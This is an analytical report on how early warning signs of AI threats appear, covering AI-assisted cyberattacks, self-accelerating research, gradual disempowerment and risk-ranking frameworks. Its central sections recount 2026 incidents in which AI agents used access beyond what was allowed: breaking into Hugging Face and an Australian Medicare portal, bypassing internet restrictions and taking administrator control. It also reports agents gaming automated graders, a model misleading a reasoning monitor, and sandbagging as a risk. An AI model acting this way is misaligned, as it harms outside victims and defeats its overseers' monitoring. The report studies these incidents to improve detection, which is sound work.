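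Almost all of these measurements describe human attackers with ordinary tools, and none isolates the effect of AI. Evidence about AI comes from tests and a few investigated cases. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks by themselves on practice networks with no active defences, but cannot yet complete a whole attack alone against a well-defended target. Casper, who is more worried, calls models at the level of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol superhumanly good at finding flaws and at persistent attacks, and expects an open-weight model to match them by around Christmas 2026.

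That date matters because AI developers have been able to see attacks that the victims missed. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts that were using its coding tool. Over the next ten days it traced a campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic could close the accounts and warn the targets, so its discovery helped to protect all of them, whereas an alarm in one victim's network would have protected only that victim. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would not have seen the activity.

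Automation can also shorten the response. Software that disconnects a suspicious machine within seconds can stop an attacker who needs 29 minutes, although it will sometimes disconnect machines that are working normally. Patching is harder to speed up because companies first have to check that the patch does not break something else.

### AI research that speeds itself up

When a company uses its models to build better models, the earliest signs appear inside the company. Its staff can see how many experiments they run, how much of the work AI does and how quickly new models improve. Outsiders see chip purchases and whatever the company chooses to publish. They usually see finished models months after staff began using them.

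Anthropic published such a figure in September 2026, in a post about measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without the company's internal records.

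The share must have doubled nearly five times in those six months, or about once every 39 days. It can't keep doubling, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. So we can't infer much from the trend about how quickly Claude could take over the remaining work, which may well be harder to automate.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. It would double in speed only if the time for half the work disappeared. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two figures can both be right, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and a company can speed up by buying more chips.

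Acceleration continues only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its ability doubles the amount of research it does in a month. If the next doubling of ability requires twice as much research as the last, it takes the same time and progress is steady. If it requires three times as much, it takes 50% longer and progress slows. Progress keeps getting faster only if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before. Anthropic's 26% figure does not show which of these is happening.

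Evidence suggests that the loop is not yet sustaining itself. People still supervise the work that Claude leads and limit its speed. METR found that AI is still weak at designing evaluations, and Naam's analysis suggests that it does worse in real research than on standard tests. Experiments also need computing power, which better software cannot supply immediately.

People's own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR team randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real programming tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much stronger, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust surveys in which a company's researchers estimate how much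 AI helps them.

None of this rules out a sustained acceleration later, and outsiders might learn of it too late. If METR's range for the current speed-up is right, AI would advance as much in the year a government took to pass a law as it would have in 16 to 36 months at the old pace. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether evidence is likely to come before a risk is "locked in", and whether they can get it sooner. It recommends developing indicators of how far AI has automated research and giving governments the expertise to check companies' claims. The indicators would help only if the law or an agreement gave officials access to companies' internal data. Even then, they could be too low if a model concealed its abilities.

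### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could weaken people's influence over institutions without an attack, a sudden breakthrough or a rebellious AI. It argues that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These groups can put pressure on institutions by striking, shopping elsewhere, refusing to cooperate or voting. If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them.

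The effects could reinforce each other. Companies that replace workers with AI gain an advantage over those that don't, and then have more money to lobby for rules that suit them. A government that gets its revenue mainly from AI companies depends less on its citizens' consent. People may also come to rely on AI for news and advice, which would make it harder for them to see what was happening or organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could eventually leave humanity permanently without power, even if each decision along the way seemed sensible.

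Many public signs suggest that people may be losing influence over their institutions, but each has other explanations. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study in which employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs lost in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment in the same industries rose among people in their fifties, and the bank could not separate the effect of AI from changes in hiring. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 school students, an AI tutor that gave direct answers improved their practice work, but after losing access to it they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used it. Neither result shows that people have lost influence over their institutions, and there is no agreed number of lost jobs that would show it.

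Slow trends also take years to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose a measure of human influence falls by one point a year but also moves up or down at random, typically by about two points. With one reading a year, it would take about six readings to be reasonably confident of a decline, and by then the measure would have fallen by five points. That delay would be acceptable if the decline became irreversible at 30 points but dangerous if it became irreversible at six, and nobody knows where the threshold is.

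Monitoring still suits this threat better than it suits the other three. If the harm takes decades, the timing condition allows years to detect it and decide what to do. There is also no single event to prevent. A ban would have to cover thousands of ordinary uses of AI, most of them beneficial, and nobody could know in advance which ones mattered. A government that follows the trend can start with small measures and strengthen or drop them as it learns more. The World Internet Conference recommends this approach for harms that accumulate slowly, and safeguards before deployment for harms that are fast and hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues also include measurement in their main proposals, including a separate figure for AI's share of the economy.

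Unlike a virus, this threat weakens the people who would have to respond to it, so monitoring can fail. By the time the figures are convincing, voters may have less power to demand a change and officials may depend on AI for advice. A government could partly guard against this by deciding now what it will do if a measure falls to a certain level. It could also prevent the few steps that would be very hard to undo, such as giving AI systems legal control of property or public offices, and monitor the rest.

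The whole argument is also open to dispute. If AI systems reliably acted for their users, people might keep their influence without doing the work, much as shareholders control a company they do not run. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would still pressure people to hand over decisions, even if AI systems did what they were told. Every economy so far has needed human workers, so the evidence consists of analogies and early trends.

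| Threat | First usable signs, and who sees them | Time from first sign to serious harm | Time needed to respond | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | Suspicious requests, seen by the developer of a closed model; infections, seen by hospitals or sewage laboratories | Weeks for a fast pandemic; a year or more for a stealthy one that surveillance finds early | US vaccine target of 130 days; 586 days to reach a billion people in the COVID-19 pandemic | Simulations based on real outbreaks; one trial of novices with 2025 models |
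| Automated cyberattack | Unusual activity, seen by the victim, a security company or the developer of a closed model | Minutes to reach a second machine; often days to a ransom demand | Seconds for automatic isolation; a median of 32 days to fix internet-facing devices | Many investigated attacks, few of them known to involve AI |
| Rapid AI research inside companies | Internal records, seen by staff; new models and company statements, seen by everyone else | Unknown | Probably a year or more for a new law | Company self-reports and one outside review with a wide range of error |
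| Gradual loss of human influence | Trends in jobs, education and politics, seen by anyone who collects the data | Probably years or decades, with no known limit | Years, and possibly longer as people lose influence | Theory and early trends with several possible causes |

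## How quickly were the AI agent incidents of 2026 noticed?

Much of the evidence on those four threats comes from simulations, forecasts and attacks by people. The 2026 incidents were real cases of AI agents entering computer systems without permission, and the developers published dates for several of them. Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which developers run with some safeguards switched off to see what a model can do.

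The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the most fully documented incident. OpenAI reconstructed it in a technical report in August, and Hugging Face gave its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by Claude models, and a later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects the dates for a case in which an OpenAI agent got into a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

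| Incident | Event | Discovery | Who discovered it | Disclosure | Lag from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| Three other Claude incidents | April for the earliest, others unknown | By 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest, others unknown |
| Google's Gemini in a cyber test | May | Unknown | Unknown | By late September | Unknown |
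| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | OpenAI | 10 September to the government, 24 September to the public | About 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | At most 5 days; 9 days for OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test | Unknown | Unknown | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | Unknown |
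| German wiki hijacked by OpenAI agents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent in a training run | 20 September | Unknown | OpenAI, apparently | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

The rows with the most gaps rely on thinner sources. The Google case comes from a Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which reports that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) dates the last incident and reports that OpenAI stopped the run.

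### Signs that staff saw and misjudged

OpenAI's staff noticed trouble three times before the agents entered Hugging Face, about 46, 14 and 6 days beforehand. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on a shared server and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cyber test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the shared server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

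OpenAI therefore had tactical warning and weeks to use it, but lost that time at the second step of the timing condition, understanding what the signs meant. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes warning signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". An outside review might have judged how avoidable the attack was, but as Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and all three warnings came earlier.

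Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face detected it early the following week. Its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected several signals that might each have looked like noise. OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

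Tracing the attack to its source required records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face knew from more than 17,000 logged events that an AI agent system had attacked it, but it did not know which model the agents used. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI led responders to agents that were attacking the company's own network. The next day, they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials after the attack, and its logs contained the name of an OpenAI server.

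AI also sped up the investigation. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked analysis of the attack records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it said such work would usually take.

### Incidents that sat in the logs

The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling suits faults that recur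 in many runs, but two of these incidents happened in a single run each, and a sample of, say, 5% of transcripts has only a 5% chance of including a particular run.

Even the July review missed the January incident, because its search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read the flagged transcripts.

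The victims were no quicker to notice the incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. In Australia, the Medicare portal repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around the restrictions. Those refusals could have been a first sign, but *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that government systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found it only when the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of older training and test activity.

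The fastest response in any of these cases was automatic and did not depend on recognizing that an AI was involved. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code for programmers. PyPI's security software removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had downloaded and run it.

### From discovery to telling the victim

How soon a developer tells the victim after discovering an incident also matters, because a victim that has not heard about it cannot change its passwords or look for further damage. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after finding the first three incidents.

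The Australian government waited much longer to be told. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, eight weeks after it happened, and reported it on 10 September in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email on 11 September, told the national cyber agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the breach. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The proposal that developers report incidents within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by nearly four weeks, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner.

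OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, did not say when it learned of the incident, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI may have noticed the incident quickly, but outsiders cannot tell.

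### New monitoring and what it cost

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training runs and tests, with the goal of covering every use in which a model has access to tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's report, staff must pause the activity themselves, and the company is still working on a way to stop tests when nobody responds to an alert.

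On 19 July, the alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. Under the new rule, the pause should have come by about 13:03, before the agents did either. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the alarm was real but let the test continue. The new rule allows that only if the alarm is false.

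OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the team could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face instead of responding to it. But the company made that estimate knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

Anthropic built a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, this live monitoring reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the three incidents disclosed in July. A second set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had persistently reasoned that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

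Neither company has said what the new monitoring costs or how many false alarms it produces. Anthropic describes the burden mainly as lost time. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and held back its riskier training environments for several weeks, some for longer. Both companies also interrupted some model training. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it began doing so in April, so the move should be counted as part of a wider security effort, not the response to the July incidents.

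### What the lags can prove

The cases show that a developer with detailed logs and skilled security staff can overlook a serious incident for months. They don't establish how long incidents typically go unnoticed, because nobody can measure the delay for those still undiscovered. A September incident that takes six months to notice won't be known until March 2027, so recent incidents will seem to have been noticed faster than they really were. The news report on Gemini described the May test as the first known case of its kind, although Claude had broken out of a test onto real systems in January.

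The longest lags also depend heavily on when somebody decided to look. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its January incident and the Medicare breach all emerged from searches that followed the Hugging Face attack. If that attack had happened a month later, each lag might have been a month longer, and without the attack the incidents might still be unknown. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

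For the same reason, the cases cannot be used to estimate *d*, the chance of timely detection in the risk formula. Anthropic found four incidents, which is what it would expect if there were four and its search caught them all, or if there were eight and it caught half. The broader search makes the first possibility more believable, though a transcript search can find only what was recorded and included in the search. After a different lapse, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said that finding the gap made it more likely that there were other similar issues it did not know about.

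Late response still helped because the harms were limited. Hugging Face cancelled stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. Opus 4.7 caused damage that was harder to undo when it copied user data in bulk from one company and deleted records there. The agents at Hugging Face needed 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. If the serious harm had become irreversible that quickly, the response would have come too late in every incident known to have taken longer to notice. OpenAI may have caught the September incident within 13 hours, but the discovery time has not been published.

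The agents also did little to hide from people. OpenAI's models sometimes tampered with their outputs to fool automated graders, but there was little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and the logs stayed intact. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. A model that concealed its actions would probably take longer to catch than any of these did.

### Did they work as warning shots?

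The Hugging Face attack quickly led to the discovery of other incidents, which is the best evidence that it was a useful warning shot. Within three days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had conducted a review and found three incidents of its own. Both companies then changed how they monitor tests, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews.

Before the July attack, OpenAI had ignored smaller warnings of the same kind. In May, June and early July, its agents communicated through channels they were not meant to use and got around restrictions, and each time OpenAI continued the tests or soon resumed them. The July attack differed because an outside victim noticed it and told the public. The Australian government and the victims of Anthropic's agents noticed nothing, so those incidents could not have warned anyone until a developer went looking. How useful an incident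 is as a warning may therefore depend more on who is attacked than on how serious it is.

People can also draw the wrong lesson at first, as Stix and colleagues cautioned. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, largely because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. By September it had withdrawn much of this assessment. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When it reran the newest model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks, but only because it had kept the transcripts and went back to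 them.

Some of the improvement attributed to the warning had already begun. In April, Anthropic started its security drive and froze changes to its training environments for about a month to fix flaws that rewarded cheating. Newer models still misbehave, though less often. In a simulated test with no legitimate solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's incident of 20 September came two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, when OpenAI had already tightened its controls. The incident is mixed evidence of improvement, because an agent got past the restrictions again but OpenAI reported it within days.

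Governments reacted more slowly than the companies, and mostly after they were affected themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal 36 days earlier, but nobody in the government knew until seven weeks after the notice. Once that breach became public, Australia set up a taskforce for what the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called an "urgent and immediate review" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). In the United States, the letter from Casar's office asked Anthropic to explain how it had missed its incidents. Neither of these inquiries into past incidents requires a developer to look for the next case or report it by a deadline.

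The incidents may also have given little warning of the larger danger, which is an agent with a goal of its own and a reason to hide it. They showed that agents will attack real systems to complete a narrow task, and the companies now test and monitor for that. An agent hiding its own goal would leave different signs. The closest case was the one in which a monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic discovered that weakness only because it already knew what the model had done.

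## How does the visibility of warning signs change which risks come first?

Companies and governments cannot prepare equally for every threat, so they have to decide which ones come first. A threat may deserve higher priority if it gives too little warning for anyone to respond in time. But such a threat also tends to leave little evidence, and people often drop threats they cannot measure from the list.

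### OpenAI's five criteria

Both effects appear in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and when it must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI gives the closest attention to a few "tracked categories", and an ability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
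|---|---|
| Plausible | People can identify a path from the ability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests can closely follow the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or cannot avoid it because no feasible remedy exists |

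The "measurable" criterion in effect requires strategic warning, because a test has to show the danger before anyone is harmed. The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion favours threats with no response window. Together they select threats that show up in tests but leave no time to respond once they start. This fits the purpose given in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is to identify what the company should prepare for. A test result can then trigger stronger safeguards, as in an if-then commitment. But a threat that leaves no time to respond and also gives no sign in tests is not measurable, so it does not qualify for tracking.

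OpenAI's tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement used to be part of a wider category called model autonomy. OpenAI separated it partly because it could cause a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in what AI can do, so the difficulty of following the danger was a reason to track it. OpenAI could include self-improvement because the company had tests for the underlying ability, even if the acceleration itself would be hard to follow.

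Few people would call nuclear weapons a lesser danger than cyberattacks, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a "research category". It studies the threat and tries to develop better tests, but does not promise to measure models' abilities in this area at each major release. It gave practical reasons, including the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material, and also explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

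Two other research categories are abilities that would make warnings unreliable. One is sandbagging, or performing differently in a test than in real use, and the other is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers. If a model sandbags, OpenAI expects evaluators to overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit for its real ability. If a model can undermine safeguards and is also highly capable in a tracked category, the company's safeguards have to withstand that. But both precautions depend on someone noticing the problem, and a model that was very good at sandbagging would give evaluators little reason to take them.

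OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion could also miss some threats that leave no time to respond, because it considers whether a feasible remedy exists but not whether anyone would know in time to use it. Suppose a virus spreads for a year before it makes people ill, and a cheap drug cures anyone who takes it in the first month. Read literally, the criterion might not cover this threat, because the harm is delayed and a remedy exists, even though hardly anyone would take the drug in time.

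OpenAI credits Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published two months earlier, as one influence on the five criteria. Meta similarly asks whether a catastrophic outcome would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists speed and irreversibility among the characteristics that contribute to a "systemic" risk, but a risk can qualify without them. A company that makes speed a requirement for including a risk will drop gradual harms altogether, while one that treats it as a contributing factor may only rank them lower.

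### The case of persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its framework until April 2025. It removed the category, saying that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI now addresses persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating influence operations, and supporting standards and laws on labelling where content comes from. The ban is preventive, while the investigations are mostly a form of response.

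This approach works best when people can see the manipulation and correct it. The World Internet Conference describes a fake video that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform took it down after people reported it.

Critics can object that persuasion is sometimes neither visible nor easy to reverse. A chatbot that influences people in private conversations leaves no public video to report. If two candidates are one percentage point apart, switching slightly more than 0.5% of voters from one to the other changes the winner. Investigators who discover this a year later cannot easily undo the result. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also placed false information among the five most severe AI risks of the next five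 years.

OpenAI did not specify whether persuasion failed only the severity criterion or the speed criterion as well, so its visibility may not have been the deciding factor. A propaganda campaign that changed an election might never meet a definition of severity based on deaths and financial losses, however quickly it worked.

Harmful manipulation has since returned in a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, including the European code and California's law on advanced models. The framework also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's own criteria had left manipulation out, but the European code requires its signatories to assess it.

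### A rewrite still to come

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical level in cybersecurity.

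No new version seems to have appeared by 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post about its safeguards from training to release. The five criteria from 2025 therefore appear to still apply, though the rewrite could change them.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. For cybersecurity, it specified no safeguards at that level and committed only to halt further development until it had specified them. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI declared Astra Critical, described the necessary safeguards but still linked to the old framework. OpenAI had weeks of notice, but the new rules were not ready when the model reached the threshold.

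### Sorting by urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences rather than by what an AI can do. A risk is more urgent when harm is already happening, similar harms spread quickly, or people have little time to intervene. Its consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether people can reverse it.

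| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Rapid response | Report incidents, coordinate platforms, warn and help the people affected |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Long-term monitoring | Track effects on different groups and adjust training, teaching and job support |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Test for dangerous abilities, restrict or postpone release, prepare for human takeover and rollback |
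| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, human review and user feedback |

The bank fraud fits rapid response, and the hidden flaw fits safeguards before deployment. A gradual loss of human influence would come under long-term monitoring, so it stays on the list even though nobody can measure it precisely. OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude this risk.

The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so assessors have to compare threats by judgement and could easily underrate a silent one. The fraud is urgent because people lose money every day, while the hidden flaw may never have harmed anybody and is urgent only because its response window is two hours. An assessor who gave most weight to existing harm would rate the flaw lower and might recommend monitoring it, which would find nothing before the trigger arrived.

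The result also depends on when the window starts. In a Stealth pandemic, people fall ill a year or more after infection. That seems to leave plenty of time if assessors count from the first infection, but hardly any if they count from the first usable sign, which may be the first illness.

Assessors are supposed to review these judgements regularly, because a threat can become more urgent as an ability spreads or as companies connect AI to important systems. They need records of incidents and near misses to do this. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting and sharing them, so most of these governments would have little evidence for moving a threat from one row of the table to another.

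### An expert ranking without a detection score

Other methods leave out warning signs entirely. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answered the same questions each round and saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons in between. For 24 AI risks, the experts rated the probability and severity of harm, who is most vulnerable, who is most responsible for acting, and their overall concern, but not how likely people were to notice each harm in time.

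"Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm by late 2030 if companies and governments continued their existing practices. With practical countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

| Risk | Among the five most severe with existing practices | Above 10% even with countermeasures |
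|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Power centralisation | Yes | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | No |
| False information | Yes | No |
| Environmental harm | No | Yes |
| Inequality and unemployment | No | Yes |

Unemployment appears in public statistics every month, so the experts evidently did not think visible harms are always easy to stop. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for acting. The people who first feel a harm may therefore depend on others to respond to it.

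The probabilities are better for comparing risks than for predicting how often catastrophes will happen. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The 24 risk categories also overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The probabilities therefore shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent, which would give at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years.

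Even the order of the risks is uncertain. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity at 3.49 out of 5. Their estimated chances of catastrophe were 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9–26.4%) and 16.6% (12.0–21.6%), respectively, but the intervals overlap.

### What a detection score would add

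Multiplying the experts' estimates by a score for difficulty of detection, as in failure mode and effects analysis, would probably count detection twice. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe under existing practices, which include whatever monitoring and response already exist. If they thought a threat would go unnoticed, they should already have given it a higher probability.

A detection score would still help people choose what to do. Suppose the visible and silent threats in the earlier example, which people detect in time in 90% and 5% of cases, each had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The visible threat's chance of starting would then have to be about 54%, compared with 16% for the silent one.

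| | Visible threat | Silent threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 15% | 15% |
| If response works 90% of the time instead of 80% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| If the chance of starting halves | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The two threats rank equally by risk, so a planner could not tell from the ranking alone that money for emergency teams should go to the one with visible warning signs.

If experts estimate only the chance that a harmful event starts, accounting for detection can change the ranking. Suppose the visible threat has a 20% chance of starting and the silent one 10%. If, given their detection and response rates, the visible threat has a 28% chance of becoming a catastrophe once it starts and the silent one 96%, their overall chances of catastrophe are 5.6% and 9.6%, and the silent threat ranks first. A survey therefore has to specify whether experts should estimate the chance that an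 event starts or the chance that it becomes a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts may have imagined different ways in which the same risk could become catastrophic, and some may also have made different assumptions about how soon anyone would notice.

### Cut-offs in the UK's risk assessment

Before a government ranks threats by likelihood and impact, it can screen out those that give little early warning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing sources from 2018 and 2021, that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

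The current time limits are less strict than that. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which explains the public version of the assessment, gives malicious risks a shorter horizon (two years) than other risks (five years) because malicious threats can change quickly. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister agreed that the main focus was on the next five years.

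A likelihood floor can exclude a threat that matters more than threats it includes. A threat with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing ten million people would kill 50 people a year on average, but falls below the reported floor. One with a 1 in 20 chance each year of killing 100 people would kill five a year on average, and would get the second-highest of the register's five likelihood scores.

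The lowest score also hides differences, because it covers every likelihood below 0.2%. If the reported floor applies, a malicious threat with a 0.002% chance of occurring within two years gets the same score as one that is almost 100 times as likely. Each of the next three scores covers only a fivefold range.

For AI, the floor may matter less than how the government classifies the risk. The Delphi experts' estimates are thousands of times higher than the floor, but the government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. Officials who assess sudden events, such as cyberattacks, must consider how AI could make them worse. Mengesha and colleagues object that this approach still leaves out the unfamiliar, sudden emergencies that AI itself might cause.

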